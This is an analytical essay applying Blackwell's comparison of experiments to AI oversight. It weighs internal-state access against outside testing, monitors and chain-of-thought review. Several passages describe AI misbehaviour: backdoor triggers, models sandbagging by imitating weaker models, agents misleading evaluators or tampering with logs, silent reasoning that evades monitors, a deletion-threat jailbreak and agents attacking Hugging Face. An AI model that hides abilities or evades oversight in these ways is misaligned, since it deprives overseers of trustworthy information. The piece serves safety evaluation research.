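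Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models. They compared the last-token lists of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They then took the ten prompts with the closest lists, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed internal states. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The algorithm needs the model's weights and one layer's internal states at every position. Recovering the prompt from the last token's list alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

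The word "invertible" in the title applies only to actual sequences of tokens, not to arbitrary lists of numbers fed into the network, as *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out. The theorem also treats the weights as exact real numbers. Von Strauss (2025) warns in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the guarantee for training may fail when developers clip the weights or updates or train at low precision. In experiments on Llama-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits.

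For long prompts, some collisions are unavoidable. If a model's last-token list has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the list holds 65,536 bits. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits, and there are more such prompts than possible lists. An insider can avoid these collisions by reading the internal states at every position.

With these qualifications, internal states and input tie on every question about the input. The injectivity theorem supplies the half of this result that does not follow from Blackwell, namely that the internal states are no worse. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the reason is not that the information is missing. That is right for facts about the prompt, but it doesn't extend to facts about the model, such as how it would behave on a different prompt. A perfect copy of the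 prompt is injective too, and it contains nothing about the model. (The result also bears on privacy, since an evaluator who has the weights and the activations from users' conversations can reconstruct what the users wrote.)

For a question about the model, both observers should have the input, and the criterion is then whether *s* still depends on the internal states given both the input and the output. Once these are fixed, the internal states can differ only because the weights differ, so anything they add must be information about the weights, such as whether the model recognises tests and treats them as special cases. If the insider already knew everything that followed from the weights, the internal states would add nothing.

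### An outsider with records of other runs

An outside regulator or evaluator may have the model's outputs from thousands of other prompts. The model produced those outputs in other runs, not from the internal states the insider is reading, so they need not be a garbling of those states, and the outsider may be better informed than the insider.

Suppose an unsafe agent cheats on 10% of tasks and a safe one on 1%. An outsider watches an agent do 100 independent tasks and flags it if it cheats at least four times. This catches 99.2% of unsafe agents and wrongly flags 1.8% of safe ones. The alarm H, which uses a single run, catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%. Because there are only two states, safe and unsafe, these error rates are enough to show that H is a garbling of the outsider's record and that the record is strictly more informative.

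In other cases, which source is worth more depends on the payoffs. Suppose a search for backdoors has the same error rates as the specific test described earlier. With the original payoffs, the search is worth less than H (0.50 against 0.66). If the loss from deploying an unsafe model were 0.5 instead of 3, the search would be worth more (0.75 against 0.71). The search can prove that a model is unsafe, which H can't do, but finding nothing is less reassuring than no alarm from H. With the original payoffs, having both would be worth 0.69, assuming their errors are independent.

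The strictness criterion doesn't carry over to such pairs. If *s* still depends on the internal states after we have seen the outsider's record, we know only that it is useful to have both. One signal can be better than another without making it redundant, a distinction Börgers also draws. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which two instruments measure the same quantity, and the error of one has twice the variance of the other's. The less precise measurement is a garbling of the more precise one. It adds nothing to the better measurement if its error is the other instrument's error plus fresh noise, but it still helps if the two errors are independent. With independent errors of variance 1 and 2 and a prior variance of 1, the remaining variance falls from 0.5 with the better instrument to 0.4 with both.

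The insider regains the advantage by reading the internal states behind all 100 of the outsider's runs. The criterion then applies as before, but to 100 inputs, outputs and sets of internal states instead of one of each. An experiment that compares a probe on a few runs with behaviour on many measures the effect of the number of runs as well as the kind of access.

### Someone who has the weights

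A person with the weights, the input and the random seed can run the model again and recompute every internal state and every token. The internal states are then a garbling of what that person already has, so a recording of them cannot improve any decision. The recording only saves computation, which is not part of Blackwell's theorem.

The person doesn't need the seed if they have the output text. Running the model over the input and output together produces the internal states at every token, up to small rounding differences between machines. So a company that keeps its weights and conversation logs can examine the internal states behind an incident months later, even if it never stored those states. It can also change the prompt and see what the model would have done, which isn't possible with only a recording of one run.

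### Weights against a complete record of behaviour

At the other extreme is a hypothetical outsider with a complete table of the AI's behaviour, which gives the probability of every possible output for every possible input. Nobody could collect this table, but it lets us distinguish what outsiders can't learn in principle from what they haven't had time to test.

The weights determine the table, so the table is a noiseless garbling of the weights. It groups together all settings of the weights that produce identical behavior. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theory of the limits of AI evaluation, likewise ranks observers by what they can tell apart, and cites Blackwell's order as a forerunner. By the strictness criterion, the weights have a strict advantage over the table only when models that behave identically can differ in the state of interest.

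For many safety questions, an overseer with the complete table of a model's inputs and outputs would not need its weights or internal states. The table shows whether the model will ever help with a certain cyberattack. It also shows every backdoor, because the input with the trigger has its own row.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that models with different aims can be impossible to tell apart by their behaviour in tests. This seems to contradict the point above, but the proof concerns incomplete tables of inputs and outputs. In one example, an agent crosses a grid with patches of deadly lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One version of the agent always takes the safe path, and another does so only when it detects guardrails. They behave identically in the tests, but a complete table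 would include rows for layouts without guardrails, where the second version takes a shortcut through the lava. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying alignment would require information beyond inputs and outputs. This may be true because testing is always finite, but the missing rows would distinguish the models in the proof just as well.

Different weights with identical behaviour are easy to find. Von Strauss mentions that one can reorder a network's neurons, or rescale them in compatible ways, without changing what the network computes. Reordering makes no difference to any overseer, but rescaling can. Take a model with just two weights, which multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. The settings *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1 give the same output for every input. A small step of gradient descent changes the product *ab* by an amount proportional to *a*² + *b*², which is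 2 for the equal weights and 100.01 for the unequal ones. So the same training example moves the model with unequal weights about 50 times as far. An overseer who wants to know how a model will behave after a customer trains it further can learn something from the weights that isn't in the table. (If the table also listed the model's outputs after every possible course of further training, this advantage would disappear.)

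Internal states may also tell more about the causes of a failure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguard by threatening to delete the model. An outside tester can establish that the prompt works, but the test doesn't show why the safeguard failed, which components were responsible or how to improve the system. The weights have a strict advantage over a complete table here if two models can fail on exactly the same prompts yet need different repairs. That seems plausible to me as an engineering matter, but it is a claim about AI models and doesn't follow from Blackwell's theorem.

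Christiano's worry about inaccessible information is mostly about information that could also be recovered from the full table of a model's inputs and outputs. If a model's representation of Alice's thoughts affects any output, such as its prediction of her next sentence, a model with a different representation would normally have a different output somewhere in the table. The weights would contain information missing from the table only about things the model stores and never uses. An overseer with the table would still have to work out which rows to read.

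## How large is the advantage, and for which decisions?

A strict advantage can be very small. Suppose a reading of a model's internal states moves the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to either 19.9% or 20.1%, with equal chances. This reading has a strict advantage over no reading, but in the deployment problem it affects the overseer's choice only if the loss from deploying an unsafe model is between about 3.98 and 4.03. Even then, the overseer gains at most 0.0025.

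The alignment researcher Alex Flint considered using Blackwell's order to define what it means for a system to know something, even when nobody trusts its answers. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner might want to switch it off if it had worked out a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, but would have much less to worry about if it had only stored recordings from which someone could derive that understanding. Flint suspected that knowledge is information selected for its usefulness across many goals. A critic objected that someone can always invent payoffs that make any piece of information useful, so the order doesn't separate relevant information from the rest. The critic added that we could restrict the payoffs, but that we could apply such fixes equally well to Shannon's measures of information.

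The objection is right about strict advantages. The proof in the previous section used a forecasting contest in which every difference in belief affects the payoff, and a real overseer's payoffs need not work that way. We can answer the objection by writing down the decisions an overseer may face and calculating what the better signal gains in each. The critic's point about Shannon's measures seems weaker to me. Once we fix the payoffs, they determine which signal is worth more, and mutual information can still be higher for the less valuable one, as it was in the comparison of H with the audit.

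### The gain in one decision

In the deployment example, where deploying an unsafe model loses 3, the internal alarm H is worth 0.23 more than the output warning O. If the loss is 0.1, the overseer deploys regardless of the signal, and both signals are worth 0.78. If the loss is 40, the overseer never deploys, and both are worth 0.

| Loss from deploying an unsafe model | Value with no signal | Value of O | Value of H | Gain from H over O |
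|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is a gain only for losses between 0.44 and 36, and it is largest at about 6.9. At that loss, an overseer who sees no warning from O is indifferent between deploying and blocking, but one who sees no warning from H would deploy.

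If the staff time and security risk of letting an evaluator read internal states are together equivalent to 0.05, this gain outweighs them when the loss is between 1 and 33.5. People who disagree about the exact loss may still agree that it falls in that range.

### The largest possible gain

An overseer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can consider the worst case. The payoffs must be on a common scale, because multiplying them all by ten also multiplies the gain by ten.

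The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a suitable measure, the deficiency, in 1964. It is the smallest error that someone with the weaker signal must make when trying to imitate the stronger one. To imitate H, an overseer with O picks a table *K* that turns each observation *o* into a fake reading *h*. The deficiency is

*δ* = min<sub>*K*</sub> max<sub>*s*</sub> ½ Σ<sub>*h*</sub> | Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *K*(*h* | *o*) *P*(*o* | *s*) − *P*(*h* | *s*) |.

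When there are only two readings, the error in each state is the difference between the imitation's alarm rate and H's. The best imitation of H always sounds the alarm when O appears and sounds it a third of the time when O is absent. It sounds the alarm for 63% of unsafe models, compared with 90% for H, and for 37% of safe models, compared with 10% for H. Both rates are off by about 27 percentage points, and no other rule has a smaller maximum error.

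The deficiency in the other direction is zero, because one can reproduce O exactly from H. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) interprets the two-way version, the Le Cam distance, as the error in reconstructing each signal from the other.

Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, proves that the deficiency equals the largest gain from the better signal over all priors and all payoffs between 0 and 1. One half of the proof takes the imitation argument from Blackwell's theorem and adds a bound. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an error of *δ* in the probabilities of the fake readings lowers the expected payoff by at most *δ*. For the other half, Wang treats the problem as a game in which one side chooses the imitation and the other chooses the payoffs and prior that penalise it most. The result is the same whichever side chooses first, so some decision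 problems must have gains as close to *δ* as we like.

In one such problem from our example, the prior probability that the model is unsafe is 63%, and a correct verdict scores 1 while a wrong one scores 0. The overseer reaches the correct verdict 90% of the time using H and 63% of the time using O, which is no better than calling every model unsafe.

An overseer who thinks 20% of models are unsafe need not worry about that case. *On Experiments* states the theorem for a fixed prior, which usually gives a smaller number. With a prior of 20%, the largest gain for payoffs between 0 and 1 is about 0.08. This maximum occurs in the deployment problem with a loss of 6.9, where the gain of 0.58 is about 0.08 of the amount at stake.

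### Choosing a signal after learning the decision

Wang mainly studies an overseer who has several signals but may consult only one, chosen after learning what the decision is. In the earlier example, the signals are the sensitive test, which misses no unsafe model, and the specific test, which never flags a safe one. For payoffs between 0 and 1, an overseer restricted to either test can do up to 0.23 worse than one with H. Choosing the better test for each decision reduces the largest shortfall to 0.15.

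For example, when a third of the models are unsafe and a correct verdict scores 1, an overseer scores an average of 0.67 with the sensitive test and 0.90 with H. An overseer who can choose between the two tests would use the specific one and average 0.83. With that choice, the worst case is an even split between safe and unsafe models, where either test averages 0.75.

To calculate this shortfall, Wang considers a lottery that picks one of the tests at random and reveals the choice to the overseer. The shortfall equals the deficiency of the best such lottery relative to H. In this example, the best lottery picks each test half the time. Agreeing on one kind of test before anyone knows the decision may therefore give up value that an evaluator would keep by choosing later.

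### A guaranteed share of the gain

Deficiency measures the gap in absolute terms. For pairs that Blackwell's order doesn't rank, we can also ask what share of one signal's benefit the other is guaranteed to provide. Kim and Obara (2026) answer this in *Weighted Garbling* by relaxing the definition of a garbling. One signal is a weighted garbling of another if we can produce its table by multiplying the probability of each reading in the other's table by a weight and then garbling as usual. The weights can't be negative or depend on the state.

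The audit from the section on Blackwell's theorem establishes the truth 70% of the time and is otherwise inconclusive. If it were conclusive 80% of the time, we could reproduce H exactly by reporting the audit's result when it was conclusive and tossing a coin when it wasn't. The alarm rate would be 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 for unsafe models and 0.1 for safe ones. Weighting the conclusive readings by 8/7 and the inconclusive ones by 2/3 raises the conclusive share from 70% to 80%. H is therefore a weighted garbling of the audit with a maximum weight of 8/7, which is the smallest maximum possible.

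Kim and Obara prove that the reciprocal of this number is the guaranteed share. In every decision problem, the audit's gain over having no signal is at least 7/8 of H's gain, and no higher share holds in every problem. In the deployment problem with a loss of 4, the overseer's payoff is 0 without a signal, 0.64 with H and 0.56 with the audit, so the audit's gain is exactly 7/8 of H's.

H has no such guarantee. When the loss is 0.1, the overseer ignores H, but an audit that proves a model unsafe still prevents a bad deployment, which raises the value from 0.78 to 0.794.

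If two signals have finitely many readings, comparing the beliefs they can produce is a quick way to check whether any guarantee exists. One signal is a weighted garbling of another exactly when every belief it can produce is an average of beliefs the other can produce. H's lowest belief in "unsafe" is below any that O can produce, so H is not a weighted garbling of O, and O guarantees no share of H's gain. For example, at a loss of 20 in the table above, O gains nothing and H gains 0.32.

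Kim and Obara also apply their weighted order to problems where the state changes over time and the overseer can take many readings before making one irreversible choice. If one signal ranks above another, it does at least as well in all such problems once the deadline is far enough away, provided the starting belief meets a mild condition.

### Overseers who take a probability at face value

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows each signal's error rates and uses Bayes' rule. In practice, an overseer may instead receive a probability from a probe or a forecasting model and act on it directly. This works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of the models given a 30% probability of being unsafe really are unsafe.

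Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) define the informativeness gap in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* For yes-or-no questions, it is the most that someone can gain by acting on one predictor's probabilities instead of another's, across all decision problems in which no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes. The measure also covers predictors that are not calibrated.

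For calibrated predictors, the gap depends on *S*(*t*), the average amount by which a predictor's probability falls below a threshold *t*, counting zero when it doesn't. The gap is twice the largest difference between the two predictors' values of *S*(*t*) at the same threshold. For H and O, the largest difference is at 12.6%, which is O's probability when no warning appears. H's probability is 3% in 74% of cases, so *S*(*t*) is 0.074 for H, and it is zero for O. The gap is about 0.15 in favour of H and zero in the other direction. How much the gap matters to people therefore depends on the thresholds at which they change their decisions.

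Poor calibration can reverse the ranking of H and O. Suppose a company calibrated H's probabilities on a collection in which only 1% of models were unsafe, but 20% of the overseer's models are unsafe. When H fires, the software reports an 8% probability that the model is unsafe, but the correct figure is 69%. In the deployment problem with a loss of 3, the overseer blocks a model only if this probability is above 25%, so an overseer who trusts the software always deploys. That earns 0.20, less than half of the 0.43 available from a calibrated O. The company could fix this without new information by recalculating the probabilities with a 20% prior.

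Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. Feng and colleagues compare two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always gives a 50% chance of rain, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. The other predicts 99% of days correctly with certainty and is slightly miscalibrated on the rest. It does at least as well as the first in every decision problem.

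They also tested four language models on forecasting the weather and Bitcoin prices. Some of the six standard methods for improving calibration reduced the calibration error but made the forecasts less useful for decisions in a substantial fraction of the tasks. An evaluator needs only pairs of predictions and outcomes to estimate the gap, and these are much easier to collect than the full tables that Blackwell's test requires. But the outcomes must be known, which is difficult for a question such as whether a model would misbehave unobserved.

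### A limit from mutual information

Mutual information can't rank signals for every decision, but it does limit how much an extra signal can help. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, a benchmark for interpretability tools, prove such a limit for the accuracy of a yes-or-no prediction. Let *Z* be everything the overseer already has, *W* the added signal and *Y* the fact to predict. Then

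accuracy with *Z* and *W* − accuracy with *Z* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *Z*)),

where both accuracies are the best possible ones. *I*(*Y*; *W* | *Z*) is the conditional mutual information, the average amount that *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has *Z*. The formula measures it in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

The proof starts from the overseer's probability *η* that the answer is yes. The best guess is right with probability ½ + |*η* − ½|, the larger of *η* and 1 − *η*. If *W* changes *η* by some amount, it can't increase this accuracy by more than that amount, so the gain is at most the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality bounds the size of each change by the square root of half the relative entropy between the new belief and the old one. The average of these square roots is no larger than the square root of the average. Since the average relative entropy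 is the conditional mutual information, the gain is at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information.

In the deployment example, the best guess about whether a model is unsafe is right 85% of the time with O and 90% with H, a gain of 0.05. H adds 0.23 bits (0.158 nats) to what O provides, so the bound on the gain is √0.079, or about 0.28.

The bound is most useful when the added information is zero. Zhong and colleagues use it to argue that if a model's answers and explanations already contain everything a tool would reveal about its behaviour, the tool can't improve predictions. Because the bound grows with the square root of the added information, a hundredth of a bit allows a gain of up to 6 percentage points, so a small positive measurement doesn't rule out a noticeable improvement.

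A signal can also carry information and leave accuracy unchanged. If only 5% of models are unsafe, an alarm from H raises the probability to 32%, and "safe" is still the best guess. The overseer is right 95% of the time with or without H. In the deployment problem with a loss of 3, however, 32% is high enough to block the model, and H raises the value from 0.80 to 0.84. An experiment that reports only accuracy would miss this gain. (Essentially the same proof limits the gain in value for any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1.)

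### Naming the question first

These measures all depend on which states we distinguish. An overseer might ask only whether a model is safe or unsafe, or might also divide the safe models into useful and useless ones. A signal that is at least as good as another for judging safety can be worse for some decisions that also depend on usefulness.

Rauh and colleagues call this paradoxical. Their three-state example, which earlier showed mutual information favouring the worse signal, also shows how this happens if we turn it into a choice between two alarms, A and B. Suppose a quarter of models are unsafe, three-eighths are safe and useful, and three-eighths are safe but useless. Both alarms fire for every unsafe model. They differ only in how they treat the safe ones:

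| Model | Share of models | A fires | B fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe and useful | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Safe but useless | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0 |

Both alarms fire for a third of all safe models, so they are equally good for any decision that depends only on safety. Suppose instead that the overseer scores 1 for deploying a useful model or blocking an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise. Blocking whenever the alarm fires is optimal with either alarm, and the overseer then scores an average of 1/2 with A and 3/8 with B.

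A carries information about the fine question only through the coarse one. Once we know that a model is safe, A doesn't help us judge whether it is useful. It seems strange, then, that A leads to better decisions here, since B is just as good on the coarse question. Rauh and colleagues point out that adding a little noise to A makes B strictly better on the coarse question without removing A's advantage on the fine one.

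Flint's critic didn't think this was a real paradox. The coarse ranking covers only payoffs that depend on whether the model is safe. The payoffs in the example also depend on whether it is useful, so the ranking doesn't apply to them. I think this reply is correct, and it means an overseer has to name the state of interest before ranking any signals.

An evaluator can easily make this mistake by testing B on a mixed collection of safe models, measuring a false-alarm rate of one third, and assuming that the same rate holds for the useful models. B will then appear to be worth 1/2 when it is worth 3/8. To avoid this, the evaluator has to measure the error rates separately for each kind of model that has its own payoffs, which requires labelled examples of each kind.

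## What can testing from outside not settle?

An evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. Showing that the model lacks the ability is much harder, because a failed test could mean either that the model can't do the task or that it didn't try. It is also hard to rule out behaviour that almost never occurs in tests but may be common in real use. Two theories published in 2026 put these limits in mathematical form.

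### What the evaluator can tell apart

Ahmed Mahran's partition theory, in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes each observer by the inputs it can tell apart, grouping those that look the same to it into a class. One observer is at least as sharp as another if each of its classes lies inside one of the other's classes. This is Blackwell's order without noise, with each possible input as a state. Mahran applies it to both the model under test and the evaluator.

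Suppose a model receives worked solutions to a maths problem. The reasoning in a solution is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is either 3 or 8, so there are four possible solutions. The evaluator reads only the final answer. In what Mahran calls an echo test, the evaluator sends the model one of the four solutions and accepts any reply it can't tell apart from the one it sent. Here, that means any solution with the same final answer.

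| Model | What it can tell apart | Echo test |
|---|---|---|
| Full reader | All four solutions | Can pass |
| Answer reader | 3 from 8 | Can pass |
| Reasoning reader | Valid from flawed | Must fail |
| Non-reader | Nothing | Must fail |

The full reader can behave exactly like the answer reader. If it receives a flawed solution ending in 8, it can ignore the flaw and send back a valid solution ending in 8, as the answer reader would. If it imitates the answer reader on all four solutions, the evaluator can't discover that the full reader can judge reasoning. This is the imitation argument from Blackwell's theorem without the random draws.

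The reasoning reader can't imitate the answer reader. It can't distinguish a valid solution ending in 3 from one ending in 8, so it gives both the same reply. That reply can't end in both 3 and 8, so the evaluator must reject it at least once. The model fails even though it can make a distinction that the evaluator misses.

Mahran proves that the same holds for any number of inputs. If a model passes the echo test on every input, it can tell apart at least everything the evaluator can. The test doesn't show how much more the model can tell apart, since a model that distinguishes far more could have given the same replies. If every input has an acceptable reply, no other test this evaluator can grade would show more about what the model can tell apart.

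Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated. METR, for example, proposed harder tasks when it could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's capabilities. If a model failed those tasks, METR could infer a limit only by assuming that the model had tried.

An evaluator who treated failure as a sign of hidden ability would make matters worse. In the example, they would flag the reasoning reader and the non-reader, which are hiding nothing, and clear a full reader that was imitating the answer reader. Mahran therefore recommends that anyone testing a method for detecting hidden abilities include some models that really are weak, to measure how often the method wrongly flags them.

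### When another monitor helps

Combining several monitors can produce a sharper evaluator, which raises the floor. Under Mahran's rule, adding a monitor lets the group tell more situations apart exactly when it separates two situations that none of the others separates. In the example, a monitor that reads only the reasoning would help, because together with the original evaluator it can tell all four solutions apart. Another monitor that reads only the final answer would add nothing.

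With the reasoning monitor in place, a full reader that cooperates can show that it understands the reasoning, which the original evaluator could not have established. A full reader that instead keeps sending back valid solutions now fails whenever the original solution was flawed. The answer reader fails in the same cases, so the monitors still can't distinguish the two.

The rule covers blind spots but not random errors. The second alarm in the section on Blackwell's theorem had the same error rates as the first, but having both raised the value from 0.66 to 0.678 because their errors were independent. The rule also counts every distinction, including ones that don't matter to the overseer. A monitor that distinguishes American from British spelling would satisfy the rule but probably provide no information about safety.

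Some monitors rely on text that the model writes. Suppose an agent writes a progress report but can't alter the system's log, and the evaluator checks the report against the log. Mahran proves that the agent can mislead the evaluator only about differences that the log doesn't show. For example, if the log lists only the files that the agent changed, the evaluator can catch a false report about a change but may miss one about which files the agent read.

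This protection fails if the agent can tamper with the log. Rein (2026) therefore argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should protect their recording and display systems as critical security infrastructure. Rein thinks current AI systems are still fairly bad at concealment, because those involved in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs.

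### How much the assumptions matter

The theory assumes that the evaluator tests every input, which is impossible for a language model. If the evaluator tests a smaller set, a pass establishes the floor only for that set.

It also assumes that the model carries no memory from one test to the next and always gives the same reply to the same input. Mahran handles random sampling by counting the random seed as part of the input. If the evaluator can't control the seed, a model that guesses may pass by luck. If the model can't tell two inputs apart, its chance of passing on both is at most 1/4. Testing each input three times lowers this limit to 1/64, or about 1.6%.

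The imitation has to be exact, and the theorem shows only that suitable replies exist. A real model might be unable to work them out, or might be wrong about how a weaker model would behave. Even if the imitation failed, the evaluator would learn only that it was not dealing with that particular weaker model. Some honest model would behave in the same odd way, so the behaviour is evidence of concealment only if we know how honest models behave.

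Finally, the theory is about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but not enough. A model that can't distinguish two questions with different correct answers will get at least one of them wrong. But a program that only copies its input can pass every echo test without being able to solve equations.

A model that exactly imitated a weaker one on every possible input would do no more harm than the weaker one, unless somebody modified it. Modifying a model can also expose hidden abilities. Mahran cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights of models that had been told to underperform. With the right amount of noise, scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. An evaluator needs access to the weights for this, but doesn't have to interpret any internal states.

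The greater danger is a model that behaves like a safe one in tests and differently in use.

### Behaviour that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly an outside evaluator can misjudge a model that behaves unsafely on certain inputs, called triggers, and exactly like a safe model on all others. This can happen without any deception. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, used by a customer who lives where it snows all the time.

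The evaluator wants to estimate the model's risk, meaning its average loss in real use, where each loss is between 0 and 1. The bound depends on four quantities:

- *ε* is the largest share of test inputs that could be triggers.
- *δ* is the smallest share of inputs in real use that could be triggers.
- *L* is the difference between the model's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs.
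- *m* is the number of test inputs, which the evaluator draws independently.

Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for either the unsafe model or its safe counterpart is at least

(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

The probability that all *m* tests miss the triggers is at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>. In that case the evaluator sees exactly what the safe model would have produced. The risks of the two models differ by at least *δL*. If a coin toss decides which model the evaluator gets, an estimate made without evidence falls on the wrong side of the midpoint half of the time, and is then off by at least *δL*/2. Multiplying 1/2, *δL*/2 and (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup> gives the bound. (A slightly different argument doubles it, because any estimate's distances from the two risks add up to at least *δL*.)

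Suppose one test input in 10,000 is a trigger (*ε* = 0.0001), but half of the inputs in real use are (*δ* = 0.5). Suppose also that the model's loss is 1 on triggers and 0 otherwise, so *L* = 1. With 1,000 tests, (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup> is 0.905 and the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. That is a large error when the unsafe model's risk is 0.5 and the safe model's is 0.

On average, the evaluator needs 10,000 tests to find one trigger. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, it needs ln(20)/*ε*, or about 30,000 tests.

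The deployment example shows how useful these tests are. As before, the model has a 20% prior probability of being unsafe, and deploying an unsafe model loses 3. The overseer blocks the model if any test reveals the unsafe behaviour and deploys it otherwise.

| Tests | Chance of catching an unsafe model | Minimum error in estimated risk | Value in the deployment problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.125 | 0.20 |
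| 1,000 | 10% | 0.113 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.046 | 0.58 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.006 | 0.77 |

After 1,000 clean tests, the overseer's belief in "unsafe" has fallen only from 20% to 18.4%. The internal alarm H, which is worth 0.66, is still far better than the outside tests then, but they become better after about 14,600 runs. For a developer that can run a model millions of times, the limit may therefore not be serious at this value of *ε*, though it would be serious if *ε* were one in a billion.

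An evaluator can also choose inputs based on earlier replies instead of drawing them at random. Srivastava's bound for this case is (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*), which is only about 0.00002 in the example. The bound is so small because it is derived from triggers scattered at random, which are on average as rare in use as in tests. To get triggers that are common in use but practically impossible to find, Srivastava has to assume that they depend on a secret the evaluator can't compute, as in cryptography. These are worst cases, and Srivastava doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces them.

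### Would white-box access remove the limit?

Srivastava also gives a bound for an evaluator with white-box access, which seems to show that looking inside solves the problem. This evaluator has a probe that detects whether an input is a trigger. The probe's quality *γ* is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it passes, minus 1. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate the risk to within *r*, except with probability *η*, using

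18 ln(12/*η*)/(*γ*²*r*²)

inputs from real use and the same number from tests. The trigger rate *ε* has disappeared from the formula.

It has disappeared mainly because the white-box evaluator receives inputs from real use and the black-box evaluator doesn't. For a probe with H's error rates, so that *γ* = 0.8, the formula requires about 15,400 inputs of each kind to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A black-box evaluator with inputs from real use could run the model on them and average the losses, without a probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava uses in the proof, 185 inputs would be enough for the same accuracy and confidence.

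In Srivastava's setup, the probe doesn't help on the test inputs, because a perfect probe fires only when an input is a trigger, and then the output already shows the unsafe behaviour. An insider and an outsider who run the same 1,000 tests would therefore find the same triggers. Internal access could give an advantage if the mechanism behind the triggers left traces in the weights, or in the internal states on ordinary inputs, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. A probe might also help when nobody can tell from the outputs whether harm has occurred.

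The theorem assumes the evaluator knows the probe's error rates exactly. Measuring them requires labelled triggers, and an evaluator looking for an unknown trigger has none. Even small errors in the assumed rates can distort the result. If the probe wrongly flags 12% of ordinary inputs but the evaluator believes the figure is 10%, a model with no triggers will appear to have them on 2.5% of inputs.

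The proof also contains an error. To estimate the average loss on triggers, Srivastava corrects the average loss on flagged inputs for the probe's mistakes. For a probe like H, this correction works only if triggers make up half of the inputs. Srivastava derives the true loss multiplied by the share of triggers, then drops that factor. The theorem uses losses on test inputs, and in our example only one test input in 10,000 is a trigger. The corrected estimate therefore settles at about 0.001 instead of 1, and the model's risk appears to be 0.0005 instead of 0.5, however many inputs the evaluator collects. A different correction could fix this, but it would not show that internal access was responsible for the improvement.

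### Visible reasoning

A model often writes out reasoning before it acts, which gives observers a source of information besides its internal states and its actions. This reasoning is also output, so the reasoning and actions together are at most as informative as the internal states behind them and at least as informative as the actions alone. They are strictly more informative than the actions if the reasoning adds something about the state of interest. For example, an agent's code may pass its tests in a way that could be either clumsy or dishonest, and the reasoning may show which.

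Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called a model's written reasoning an opportunity for safety but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that monitoring it depends on. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks. The text must be readable, and it must match the computation the model performed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and it must do better with the reasoning than with the actions alone. This last condition is a practical version of strict advantage, and a developer can test it by running a monitor with and without the reasoning.

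Visible reasoning has probably been valuable so far. OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would likely have caught its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if the monitor had been running. But the value of visible reasoning, like that of any signal, depends on the question. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about why a model gave an answer from questions about the steps it took. Text that reveals every step of a calculation may still leave out what influenced the answer.

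UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of having one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning, which the institute's tests suggest is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was on problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model has to write out at least some of its work when a task is too hard to do silently, so as silent ability grows, the text can leave out more. The result shows that models need written working less than they did, but it doesn't show that they plan harmful actions silently.

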